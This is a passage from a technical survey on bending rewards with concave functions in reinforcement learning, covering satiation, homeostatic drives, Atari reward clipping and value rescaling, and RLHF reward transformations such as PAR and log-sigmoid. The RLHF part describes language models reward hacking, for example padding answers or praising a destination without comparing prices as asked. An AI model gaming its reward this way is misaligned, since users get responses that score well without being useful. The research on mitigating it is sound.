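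In four discrete test environments, the pruned method scored between 2% and 42% higher than SubPO. In a simulated walking task, it covered 2,636 units, compared with 2,612 for SubPO. Anand and colleagues write that the method has a constant-factor guarantee under simplified assumptions, but their theorems cover only its running time, the hardness of the problem and the formula for the policy update. None of them bounds the reward the agent may lose when the algorithm discards a state that mattered.

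## Paying out a concave function of the running total

A designer can make the thousandth apple count for less than the first, even after a long pause, by applying a concave function to the running total of reward. For example, the agent could maximize the square root of its return.

### Why an ordinary reward is not enough

A designer cannot create this objective just by changing the reward for each state and action. Skalse and Abate prove that if two reward functions rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. No new reward can therefore make the return equal the square root, the logarithm or any other curved utility of the original return on every sequence.

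For example, suppose an agent can take zero, one or two apples at each step, and γ = 0.5. Taking two apples at the first step and none afterwards gives a return of 2, and so does taking one apple at every step, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Any function of the return must therefore give these two sequences the same value. A new reward can give them equal returns only if its value for one apple is exactly halfway between its values for none and for two, but a concave curve would put it above halfway.

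The general proof relies on the fact that, when γ is at least 0.5, a sequence that mixes two actions can split the discounted steps between them in any proportion. Below 0.5, some proportions are impossible. With γ = 0.4, for example, the apple agent's return is at least 1 if it takes the first apple and at most 0.67 if it doesn't. The proof assumes only that sequences with equal original returns have equal new returns, so it also rules out functions that level off or peak.

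Skalse and Abate also give a more intuitive reason. An ordinary reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but under a concave objective the best action may depend on what the agent has already earned. For example, if the effort for each apple subtracts 0.1 from the objective, the square-root agent should stop after 25 apples. But its environment has only one state, so a policy based only on the state treats the 25th and 26th apples the same.

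The theorem has three limits:

- **It covers every conceivable sequence**, including those that a given environment makes impossible. If the states form a tree, so that only one history leads to each state, a designer can build a reward for any transformation of the return. Skalse and Abate consider this a weak escape, because the designer would have to know the environment in detail and the reward would fail in a different one.
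- **It concerns the ranking of sequences, not just the best policy.** For any policy that picks one fixed action in each state, some ordinary reward makes that policy optimal.
- **It assumes that γ is at least 0.5.** Skalse and Abate do not know whether this exact threshold is necessary, but some lower limit is. With γ = 0.1, an agent whose three actions earn 0, 1 and 2 ranks all sequences exactly as it would if they earned 0, 1 and 3, because the first difference between two sequences outweighs everything after it. Yet neither return is a multiple of the other plus a constant. Since designers usually set γ to 0.9 or more, this limit rarely matters in practice.

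### Paying the increase

The way round the theorem is to add the running total to the agent's state. After each step, the designer pays the agent

f(new total) − f(old total)

in place of the original reward. With the square root and no discounting, successive apples pay 1, 0.414, 0.318 and 0.268, which add up to √4 = 2. The thousandth apple pays 0.016, however long the agent has waited since the last one. That is still more than nothing, so the agent stops only if taking an apple has some other cost, such as effort.

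This record has far fewer possible values than a full history. After 20 steps, the apple agent has 21 possible totals but more than a million possible sequences of taking and leaving.

The payment has the form of a potential-based shaping term with f(total) as the potential, but it replaces the apple reward instead of adding to it. The payments telescope to f(final total) − f(starting total), and f(final total) depends on how many apples the agent took. It is 5 after 25 apples and 0 after none. If the designer set the final potential to zero, as potential-based shaping requires when an episode ends, every policy would earn the same amount.

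### What discounting requires of the function

With a discount factor below 1, later payments shrink and the sum no longer telescopes to a function of the return. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, solve this by changing how the agent records its total. After each reward r, the agent updates its stock c to

c′ = (c + r)/γ

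With γ = 0.9 and a starting stock of 0, the first apple raises the stock to 1.11 and the second raises it to 2.35. Discounting makes an earlier apple count for more than a later one, so dividing by γ keeps past rewards in proportion to the next one. After t steps, γᵗ times the stock equals the starting stock plus the discounted return so far.

Their Theorem 20 then gives a reward that makes the agent maximize the expected value of f(starting stock + return):

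αf(c′) − f(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

The agent learns from this reward with a new discount factor α in place of γ. The theorem requires that, for every stock c,

f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

where α is at most 1, and below 1 whenever γ is. In other words, shrinking the stock by γ must have the same effect as shrinking the function's value towards f(0) by α. In endless discounted tasks, f must also be Lipschitz, which means that its steepness never exceeds some fixed limit. In tasks with a fixed maximum length, the average size of the new rewards must be bounded instead.

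Substituting the condition into the reward simplifies it to f(c + r) − f(c). The transformed reward is therefore still the increase in f caused by the latest original reward, and the stock is rescaled only between steps. For the square root with γ = 0.9, α is √0.9, or about 0.949. The first apple gives a reward of 1, and the second gives √2.11 − √1.11 = 0.399. Their discounted sum is 1 + 0.949 × 0.399 = 1.378, which is the square root of 1.9, the original return from two apples.

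Many familiar functions fail at least one of the requirements. In the table, min(c, −c) is the negative of the stock's distance from zero.

| Function | Scaling condition when γ is below 1 | Lipschitz | Tasks the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(c, 0) | met, α = γ | yes | finite and endless |
| min(c, −c) | met, α = γ | yes | finite and endless |
| −c² | met, α = γ² | no, ever steeper | finite |
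| √c | met, α = √γ | no, vertical at zero | finite |
| ln(1 + c), for c ≥ 0 | not met | yes | finite, undiscounted |
| 1 − e^(−c), for c ≥ 0 | not met | yes | finite, undiscounted |

The piecewise-linear functions pass because their slope changes only at zero. The designer sets the threshold by choosing the starting stock. If the agent starts at −3 and there is no discounting, min(c, 0) gives a reward of 1 for each of the first three apples and nothing for any more. The agent is then indifferent between taking another apple and leaving it, so a designer who wants it to stop needs to add a small penalty for taking apples or use a function that falls past the threshold. For example, min(c, −c) gives a reward of −1 for every apple after the third.

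Moving the starting stock also lets a designer use the quadratic utility c − 0.05c², which fails the scaling condition as written. The utility equals 5 − 0.05(c − 10)², so it peaks at ten apples. The designer can therefore start the stock at −10 and use −0.05c², which meets the condition.

The theorem doesn't cover the square root in endless tasks because the square root is too steep at zero, but this steepness causes no problems in the apple example. Each payment is at most 1, and the discounted payments still add up to the square root of the original return because the square root is continuous.

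For the logarithm and the exponential, the agent needs to keep a different record. Ávila Pires and colleagues say that earlier methods tracked two numbers, the discounted return so far and the current discount γᵗ, and suspect that tracking both removes the scaling condition. The designer could then give the agent the increase in f of the discounted return as its reward at each step, with no further discounting.

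With an exponential function, past rewards do not affect which future plan is best in a finite task without discounting, because they only multiply the term e^(−future return) by a constant. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a proof that only linear and exponential functions can be optimized without a stock in such tasks. Doing without a stock saves memory, but the exponential is a poor choice for a designer who wants past rewards to matter, unless the designer adds a separate penalty outside the function.

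### Agents that learned to stop at a target

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested whether neural networks can learn to use a stock. Their agent learned the whole distribution of future returns for each state, stock and action, instead of training on the payout reward. It then chose the action with the highest average f(stock + return). With f(c) = min(c, −c), the agent should bring its return as close as possible to a target, the negative of its starting stock.

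The first test used a four-by-four grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, and γ = 0.997. An ordinary agent would collect as many 2s as it could. The researchers trained 30 agents independently and tested each on eight targets from −8 to 7, changing only the starting stock. Returns differed from the target by at most 0.15 on average. For a target of 5, the average return was 4.98. This accuracy required varying the starting stock at random during training.

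These targets are discounted returns, which an agent can also adjust by waiting. In a second grid with γ = ½, agents matched five targets between 0.06 and 1 to two decimal places by timing their visits to the rewarding square. This could surprise a designer who has a number of apples in mind. With γ = 0.9 and a target of 3, three apples in a row give a return of only 2.71, so the agent could wait nine steps and take a fourth apple, which would add 0.28.

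Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained agents to reach chosen scores in the video game Pong, where winning a point is worth 1 and losing one is worth −1. Over 12 training runs, the average error was between 0.14 and 0.29 for targets from −4 to 2. For a target of 4, agents reached only 2.26. They suspect that the training data contained too few useful examples of such high scores.

Two changes made the Pong task manageable. The researchers cut each episode from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, because with γ = 0.997 a point scored after 25 seconds changes the return by only 0.32. They also rewrote the stocks in stored experience, a technique they call stock editing. The agent's stock doesn't affect how the ball moves, so one recorded rally can train the agent for many different stocks. Without stock editing, they could not reproduce the results.

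Another grid experiment shows how a satisfied agent can still take too much. Agents had to finish quickly while collecting at least a set amount, and each unit of shortfall cost as much as 50 extra steps. When the required amount was 1, they collected 1.41 on average and took 11.6 steps, although eight would have been enough. When the researchers raised the cost of a shortfall tenfold, the agents collected 3.38. They collected 1.73 even when they did not need to collect anything. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute this to small errors in the agents' estimates, since a steep penalty magnifies any apparent risk of falling short. (Their printed objective subtracts the time term, which is already negative. Taken literally, it would reward delay.)

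### Rewards that peak at a set point

A function with a peak makes further apples harmful to the agent, so it can stop without any outside cost. Researchers who study animal behaviour use this idea to model hunger and thirst. In their terms, the body has a set point for each need, and "drive" measures how far it is from those points. Keramati and Gutkin (2011), in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, define the drive as

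d = (Σ |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where the sum runs over all needs, and n and m are constants. As in Metoyer's experiments, the reward is the fall in drive, which is the payout formula with f = −d.

For a single need with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. If the set point is three apples and the agent starts with none, the first three apples reduce the drive from 9 to 4, then to 1, then to 0, so they give rewards of 5, 3 and 1. A fourth apple would give −1 and a fifth −3, so the agent takes three and stops.

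Rewards diminish in this way only if n is larger than m. If n and m are equal and the agent has a single need, every apple up to the set point gives the same reward. Keramati and Gutkin print the condition as m > n > 2, which is the wrong way round for their formula and would make successive apples give more reward as the agent approached its set point. A later review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, correctly puts the larger exponent inside the sum.

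The formula also makes the reward for meeting one need depend on the agent's other needs. Suppose n = m = 2, so that the drive is straight-line distance, and the agent is three apples short. If it isn't thirsty, the next apple lowers the drive from 3 to 2 and gives a reward of 1. If it is also four units short of water, the same apple lowers the drive from 5 to 4.47 and gives a reward of only 0.53. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with experiments in which thirst weakened animals' responses for food.

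### What the drive-reducing agent maximizes

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent maximizing these discounted rewards also minimizes its discounted future drive. Writing d₀ for the starting drive, d₁ for the drive after one step and so on, the total reward is

d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The agent cannot change d₀, so it does best by keeping later drives low. Without discounting, the rewards would telescope to the overall fall in drive, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a path that stays close to the set point.

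The same result follows from potential-based shaping, a connection that Yoshida and colleagues also note. The reward d − d′, where d′ is the next drive, equals (d − γd′) − (1 − γ)d′. The first term is a shaping term with potential −d, which does not affect the best policies. The second penalizes the agent for its drive at every step.

Ávila Pires and colleagues write that their reward construction is the same as Keramati and Gutkin's. The payment formulas match, but under discounting the two agents update their running totals differently. Ávila Pires and colleagues' total grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step, while the level of food in the body in Keramati and Gutkin's model does not. A set point of three apples in Keramati and Gutkin's model therefore means three actual apples, rather than a discounted return of 3, which an agent can reach by waiting and taking more apples.

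An agent that plans ahead can nevertheless overshoot its set point. Keramati and Gutkin describe an animal that is warned before it enters a cold place. If the cold will lower its temperature by two degrees and the discount factor is close to 1, the animal does best to shiver beforehand and warm up by about one degree. With a squared drive, being one degree too warm and then one degree too cold gives a total of 2, whereas waiting and becoming two degrees too cold gives 4. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulation in which an agent learned to do this when it heard a bell. By the same logic, an apple agent that expects a shortage would overeat before it begins, when others may also need the apples.

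### Needs that return

In the 2011 model, the agent's internal state changes only when it acts, so an agent that reaches its set point never has to eat again. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) lets the body's state drift over time and defines the reward as the rate at which the drive falls. It proves that the link between reward and discounted drive still holds in continuous time.

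This drift turns a one-off limit into a steady rate of consumption. If the apple agent uses up one apple every three steps, it has to take one in three apples to stay near its set point. Later apples become worth taking again, as under diminishing reward shaping, but here it is because the agent has used up the earlier ones. The designer sets the rate of use, which determines the share of apples the agent takes in the long run.

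Laurencon and colleagues tested their model in a simulated two-dimensional world with unlimited supplies of several resources, each at a fixed location. The agent could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep, and it became tired if it moved too much or stayed awake too long. It had no initial model of how its body would respond to its actions, so one neural network learned to predict those responses. Another estimated future discounted drive.

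After training, the estimated future drive was lower near whichever resource the agent lacked, which suggests that it had learned where to go for each need. Laurencon and colleagues published maps of these estimates but did not report how much the agent consumed or compare it with an ordinary reward-maximizing agent. The experiment supports the claim that agents can learn to meet their needs, but it doesn't test how much of the resources they leave behind. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) later applied the drive-reduction reward to pairs of agents. In one condition, each agent could also observe its partner's internal state, which it would need to respond directly to its partner's hunger.

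Each additional need makes learning harder, because the agent has to learn what to do for every combination of internal and external states. Keramati and Gutkin warn that although convergence is guaranteed in theory, the number of combinations makes learning "rather impossible in practice". They suggest exploiting the fact that the outside world usually changes in the same way whatever the agent's needs are. Stock editing in Pong relied on the same fact, but the agent had only one number to track.

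## Bending each reward separately

A designer can avoid a running total by applying the curve to each reward as it arrives. The agent then maximizes

f(r₀) + γf(r₁) + γ²f(r₂) + …

Bending each reward separately needs no extra memory, and Q-learning still converges under its usual conditions. But the curve devalues only large rewards, not repeated ones. An agent that collects apples one at a time gets as much reward for the thousandth as for the first, so it always has a reason to collect more.

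The curve does change how the agent chooses between large and small hauls. Suppose the apple agent can either pick one apple every two steps or spend five steps opening a crate of nine apples. The table gives the average reward per step.

| Reward the agent learns from | Single apples | Crates | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1.8 | crates |
| Square root of each reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | crates |
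| Each reward capped at 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | single apples |

If a crate took seven steps to open, the square-root agent would also switch to single apples, because crates would give it a reward of only 0.43 per step. It would then collect less than half as many apples, but would keep collecting them forever.

Diminishing reward shaping, by contrast, does not discourage large hauls. A designer who wants to discourage both large hauls and repeated taking could bend each reward first and then multiply it by the factor for recent takings. Even then, five apples in one step earn a larger reward than one apple (2.24 against 1), so the agent takes the smaller haul only if the larger one requires more time or effort or reduces how many apples it can collect later.

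### Reward clipping in Atari agents

The cap in the last row is called reward clipping, and researchers introduced it to stabilize training, not to restrain agents. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes agents that learned seven video games with the same network design and settings. Scores differ greatly between games, so the researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This let them use the same learning rate for every game, but they acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Researchers later limited rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect when scores are whole numbers.

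For gains, clipping is an extreme concave function, linear up to 1 and flat above that. For losses it is convex and becomes flat below −1, so losing 100 points is no worse than losing one.

The agent therefore pursues frequent rewards instead of large ones. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points but a clipped agent receives 1. According to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), clipping can simplify learning and work well when reward frequency is a good stand-in for the score. This was often true in Atari, since collecting many rewards of any size suits the design of many of the games (*Return-based Scaling*, 2021).

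Bowling is an exception. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot et al., 2018) points out that in a one-throw game, an agent trained on clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer knocking down ten pins to one. In the full game, Rainbow, an earlier agent trained on clipped rewards, scored 30, less than the 35 that random play achieves. The paper's agent learned from the original rewards and scored 216. It also learned from recordings of a human expert, so clipping may explain only part of the difference.

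Clipping is harmless if every reward already lies between −1 and 1, as in Pong. It is also harmless if all non-zero rewards have the same magnitude, because it then only rescales them.

### Changing the scale but not the objective

Large rewards cause trouble because they produce large updates to the network. In van Hasselt and colleagues' analysis, doubling the values a network must predict quadruples the updates to its lower layers. A designer can solve this problem without changing the agent's goal.

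Their method, Pop-Art, keeps the original rewards and rescales the network's predictions. It tracks the mean and standard deviation of the values the network should predict, then subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation. When these statistics change, the algorithm adjusts the last layer so that predictions in ordinary units stay the same. For example, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, an output of 2 means 25. If the mean becomes 15 and the standard deviation 20, the adjusted layer outputs 0.5, which still means 25. The agent converts its predictions back to ordinary units before using them in an update, so subtracting the mean doesn't distort its choices the way subtracting a constant from every reward can when episodes end.

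#### Square-root value rescaling

Pohlen and colleagues used a curve, but applied it to the agent's value estimates instead of its rewards:

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz, with ε = 0.01

This compresses a value of 10 to 2.42 and a value of 1,000 to 40.6. The agent stores compressed estimates and updates them towards

h(r + γ max h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

where h⁻¹ reverses the compression. At each step, the agent expands its estimate for the next state, adds the new reward at full size and compresses the total. For the apple agent with γ = 0.9, the Q-values of 10 for taking and 9 for leaving become 2.42 and 2.25. Taking is still better, so the agent still takes every apple.

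Pohlen and colleagues prove that this method preserves the optimal policy if the environment is deterministic, or if h is a straight line through zero with a positive slope. With a curved h and random outcomes, the agent averages compressed values, which can change its choice. Suppose an episode ends with Skalse and Abate's choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0. The sure 5 has a compressed value of 1.50 and the gamble averages 1.29, so the agent is risk-averse and takes the sure 5, even if the designer wanted only stable training.

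Randomness also weakens the guarantee of convergence. Expanding an estimate can magnify its error before the agent discounts and compresses it again, so an update may not shrink errors as it does in ordinary Q-learning. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the update is still a contraction, meaning that it always shrinks errors overall, if

γ < 1 / (L × L′)

where L is the steepest slope of h and L′ is the steepest slope of its inverse. For their function these are 0.51 and 100, so γ would have to be below about 0.02. They used 0.999. Breaking the condition does not mean that learning will fail, since in a deterministic environment the exact updates converge for any γ below 1. Even when the condition holds, though, the estimates may settle on values that favour a different policy.

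With a deeper network, the full system beat an average human player on 40 of 42 Atari games. In tests on six games, it did significantly worse without the rescaling or with Pop-Art in its place. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this kind of compression became the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards. *Agent57* (2020) also used it. The games may have suited this method, because the Atari console is deterministic by design, as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out.

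#### Logarithmic mapping

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, had a different problem. With a low discount factor, the difference in value between the best and second-best action varies enormously from state to state, and they suspected that this was why neural networks and other approximate learners did badly.

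Suppose γ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 lies some steps away. One step from the reward, heading towards it is worth 1, while first moving away and then coming back is worth 0.25, a difference of 0.75. Eleven steps away, the difference is only 0.0007. On a logarithmic scale both differences are 1.39. They therefore stored estimates as

f(x) = c ln(x + γᵏ) + d

The constants c and d set the scale and starting point, and k determines the smallest value that the agent can represent accurately, which is roughly γᵏ.

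By Jensen's inequality, averaging logarithms underestimates the value of uncertain outcomes. Van Seijen and colleagues avoid this by splitting each update into two parts:

1. The agent converts its stored estimate to ordinary units and moves it a small fraction, β_reg, of the way towards the new target.
2. It converts the result to the logarithmic scale and moves the stored estimate a fraction β_log of the way towards it.

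The logarithm is almost a straight line over a small enough change, so the error nearly disappears. Logarithms require positive numbers, so to handle negative rewards, the agent learns separate values for gains and losses and subtracts one from the other in ordinary units.

Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the original optimal Q-values, even with random outcomes, if β_reg shrinks to zero and the product of the two fractions meets the usual conditions on a learning rate. The proof assumes a table of values, so it does not cover their Atari agents, which used a neural network and kept β_reg at 0.1. In a simpler task with a chain of 50 states, the method learned well at low discount factors where ordinary Q-learning with approximate values failed.

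The table shows when each method preserves the original optimum.

| Method | Does the original best policy remain best? |
|---|---|
| Concave function of each reward | not in general; yes if zero stays zero and all other rewards are the same positive number |
| Clipping at −1 and 1 | not in general; yes if all rewards are within the limits or all non-zero rewards have the same magnitude |
| Pop-Art | yes, since the objective is unchanged |
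| Square-root value rescaling | yes in deterministic environments; not always with random outcomes |
| Logarithmic mapping | yes, with a table of values and β_reg shrinking to zero |

Even a method that preserves the optimum can change what an agent learns in practice. *Return-based Scaling* notes that nonlinear rescaling of values shrinks large errors but not small ones, which shifts the emphasis of learning toward the small ones.

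### One score for each response

Researchers also bend rewards when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to score the preferred response higher. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

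Each response gets one score, so apart from the drift penalty, bending the reward is the same as bending the return. The curve only reduces the gain from pushing a single response's score ever higher, and doesn't create satiation over time. Each prompt starts a new episode with no record of earlier scores, so the thousandth good response gets as much reward as the first.

This is useful because very high scores are often misleading. A language model can exploit flaws in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with the price of a Las Vegas trip. The trained model praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length but never compared the prices.

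### The Inada Reward Transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, based their curve on the isoelastic function from economics. For a score r, the Inada Reward Transformation is

- U(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ
- β(r − τ) if r is at most τ

where U is the isoelastic function, which is the natural logarithm when α = 1. The transformation has three parameters:

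- The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score.
- The penalty factor β sets how steeply the reward falls below the threshold.
- The curvature α, which the paper calls γ, sets how quickly further gains shrink above it.

The name comes from the Inada conditions, which require the benefit of having a little more of something to be infinite when a person has none and to fall to zero as they have more and more. The transformation meets only the second condition, because its slope is always β below the threshold.

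Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness score, then added the untransformed helpfulness score. After searching over a few settings, they chose τ = 0, β = 2 and α = 1. With these values, a harmlessness score of 3 becomes 1.39 and a score of −3 becomes −6.

A larger language model from the same family compared the responses with those of a baseline model trained on the plain sum of the two scores. The win rates below exclude ties. The last two rows show the results without the extra penalty or without the curvature.

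| Version | Harmlessness win rate | Ties | Helpfulness win rate | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (β = 2, α = 1) | 0.75 | 55% | 0.52 | 19% |
| No extra penalty (β = 1, α = 1) | 0.88 | 82% | 0.07 | 45% |
| No curvature (β = 2, α = 0) | 0.65 | 52% | 0.60 | 16% |

The transformed model became more harmless without becoming less helpful. But the 75% figure makes the gain in harmlessness look larger than it was, because it excludes ties, which made up more than half of the harmlessness comparisons. With ties included, the judge preferred the transformed model about 34% of the time and the baseline about 11%.

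Diminishing returns above the threshold contributed little to this result. If each tie counts as half a win, the full version scores 0.61 for harmlessness and 0.52 for helpfulness. The version without curvature scores 0.57 and 0.59, a slightly higher average. The steeper penalty for harmful responses seems to matter more.

The result for the version without the extra penalty is harder to explain. This version gives harmlessness no more weight than the baseline does at any score, yet the model often avoided answering and lost nearly every helpfulness comparison that was not a tie. Differences between training runs may have contributed.

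In May 2026, Maura-Rivero and colleagues presented a workshop version with the same formula and main results, so it is not an independent replication. They note that they tested only small models and that the results are sensitive to the choice of parameters.

### Log-sigmoid and bounded rewards

The transformation that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed has a stronger theoretical basis. Most reward models assume that the probability of people preferring one response to another is σ(the difference in their scores), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function. Wang and colleagues call a response "good" if people would prefer it to a reference response. They want the model to respond as the starting model would if it kept only its good responses, with a setting for how strongly to favour them. They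 prove that the right reward for this goal is

log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of the reference response. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With a penalty weight of 1, training on the raw scores makes the second response about ten times more likely relative to the first. With the log-sigmoid, this factor is only 1.01. Improvements to poor responses keep almost their full effect: going from a 1% to a 10% chance raises the relative probability 10 times, compared with 11 under the raw scores.

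The reference is essential because only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the score that 85% of responses fall below, which they estimated by sampling 64 responses to each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that". Subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference, and applying the curve without a reference made results worse.

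Training with both steps did better than training on the raw scores at every level of drift from the starting model. The trained models also relied less on tricks that reward models score highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling the user to consult a doctor or lawyer.

Fu and colleagues left out the logarithm and used σ(r − r_ref), averaged over several reference responses. They call this method Preference as Reward (PAR) because σ(r − r_ref) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. The PAR reward always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid has an upper bound but no lower bound.

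The curves treat bad responses very differently. The table shows how much reward a small improvement adds, per unit of score.

| Reward | 5 below the reference or threshold | At that point | 5 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inada, with β = 2 and α = 1 | 2 | drops from 2 to 1 | 0.17 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| PAR | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.007 |

PAR is not concave below the reference, and it adds little reward for improving a very bad response. Fu and colleagues chose it because a language model starts out close to the reference, where PAR is steepest, and each further increase in score then adds less reward.

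They compared several methods by training Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the trained models' responses against the starting model's. The win rates in this table are adjusted for length, because judges tend to favour longer responses.

| Training reward | Win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 899 |
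| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The log-sigmoid did far better than the raw score but still left the model slightly worse than before training. This result only partly supports Wang and colleagues' findings, though the two teams used different models, data and drift penalties.

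The clipped score probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises as training pushes scores up. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce reward hacking.

The rescaled score did well even though rescaling is linear at any given moment. So some of the benefit may come from the curve less than from smaller rewards, which make the drift penalty relatively stronger. Fu and colleagues also found that a stronger drift penalty helped by itself. But when they trained for twice as long, the rescaled score's win rate fell while PAR's stayed high.

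The reward model's errors help explain why a ceiling is useful. Its estimate of how often a response would beat the reference matched the judge's verdicts up to about 80%. Above that, higher estimates no longer reliably indicated better responses.

The advantage of PAR varied with the model and the training algorithm. With PPO, training on raw scores eventually drove the win rate of the larger Gemma2-9B to zero, while PAR remained stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward. PAR's advantage was also smaller with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of learning a value estimate. Under GRPO, PAR reduced reward hacking in Llama3.1-8B but did not stop it, and the final win rate was about 62%, compared with 52% for the raw score. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that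 PAR does little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main benefit is keeping performance high for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops.

*DocPO* (2026) later tested related curves on models that convert documents into structured text. A sigmoid of the reward scored 91.05, compared with 90.53 for a straight line that rewarded only results above 0.8, and 88.32 for a reward based on rank within a group of attempts. A method designed for the task scored 92.18 and did not require choosing the sigmoid's centre and slope by hand.

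## The risk aversion that results

A concave curve can make an agent risk-averse, but which gambles the agent turns down depends on where the designer applies the curve.

Suppose the apple agent can either take four apples for certain, spaced far enough apart that none affects the reward for another, or toss a coin that yields nine apples on heads and none on tails. The gamble averages 4.5 apples, so without discounting, an agent with the original reward accepts it. The table gives each option's value under three transformations. The gamble's value can depend on how the nine apples would arrive.

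| Reward the agent learns from | Four certain apples | Gamble: nine spaced out | Gamble: nine on consecutive steps | Gamble: nine at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Square root of the total | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Square root of each reward | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Step to zero, W = 3, threshold 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The agent refuses the gamble however the apples arrive if the transformation takes the square root of the total. Taking the square root of each reward instead makes the agent refuse only if the nine apples come in one crate.

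Under diminishing reward shaping, the agent refuses the crate only if the apples come on nine consecutive steps. It can then earn a reward for at most seven of them, by taking three, waiting, taking three more, waiting again and taking the last. If all nine arrive in a single step, the factor does not reduce their reward, so the agent accepts the crate that the previous agent refused.

Satiation and risk aversion are therefore different properties. The agent with the windowed rule values apples less after three in a row, but it still accepts the gamble when the apples are spaced out. Taking the square root of each reward makes an agent refuse the crate, even though it values each single apple as much as the last.

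Even for the running total, where one curve produces both reduced greed and risk aversion, an agent can have the first with little of the second. The square-root agent still refuses the gamble if it already has six apples, but accepts it with seven, because the sure option is then worth √11 = 3.317, less than the gamble's average of ½(√16 + √7) = 3.323. An agent with a thousand apples gains almost nothing from one more, but it is close to indifferent to risk over a few apples.

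The same confusion can arise when researchers observe only the choices someone makes. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that someone who prefers a small certain sum to a small chance of a fortune may dislike risk, or may have no use for a fortune.

### The Arrow-Pratt measure

The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt gave the standard measure of how cautious a curve makes an agent. For a function f of the total c, absolute risk aversion is

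A(c) = −f″(c) / f′(c)

Here f′ is the slope of the curve and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope means that doubling every reward leaves the measure unchanged, as it should, since doubling doesn't alter any choice.

To avoid the risk of a small gamble, the agent will give up about ½ × A × variance from the gamble's average outcome. The nine-or-none gamble has an average of 4.5 apples and a variance of 20.25. For a square-root agent with 100 apples, A is about 0.0048 near the average outcome, so the agent will give up about 0.05 apples. It therefore values the gamble the same as getting about 4.45 apples for certain.

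| Function | Absolute risk aversion | As the total grows |
|---|---|---|
| √c | 1/(2c) | falls |
| ln c | 1/c | falls |
| 1 − e^(−αc) | α | stays the same |
| c − αc², below its peak | 2α/(1 − 2αc) | rises |

The exponential is the only one of these transformations with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). With α = 0.1, the agent values the gamble at 3.5 apples however many it already has, so it always chooses four apples over the gamble.

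Repetition also affects the two kinds of agent differently. Suppose an agent with no apples must accept or refuse four independent rounds of the gamble as a package. The square-root agent refuses a single round but accepts the package, because the expected square root of its apples is 4.015 with the package and √16 = 4 with the sixteen certain apples. A CARA agent that refuses one round also refuses a package of any number of rounds.

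### Rabin's argument about small stakes

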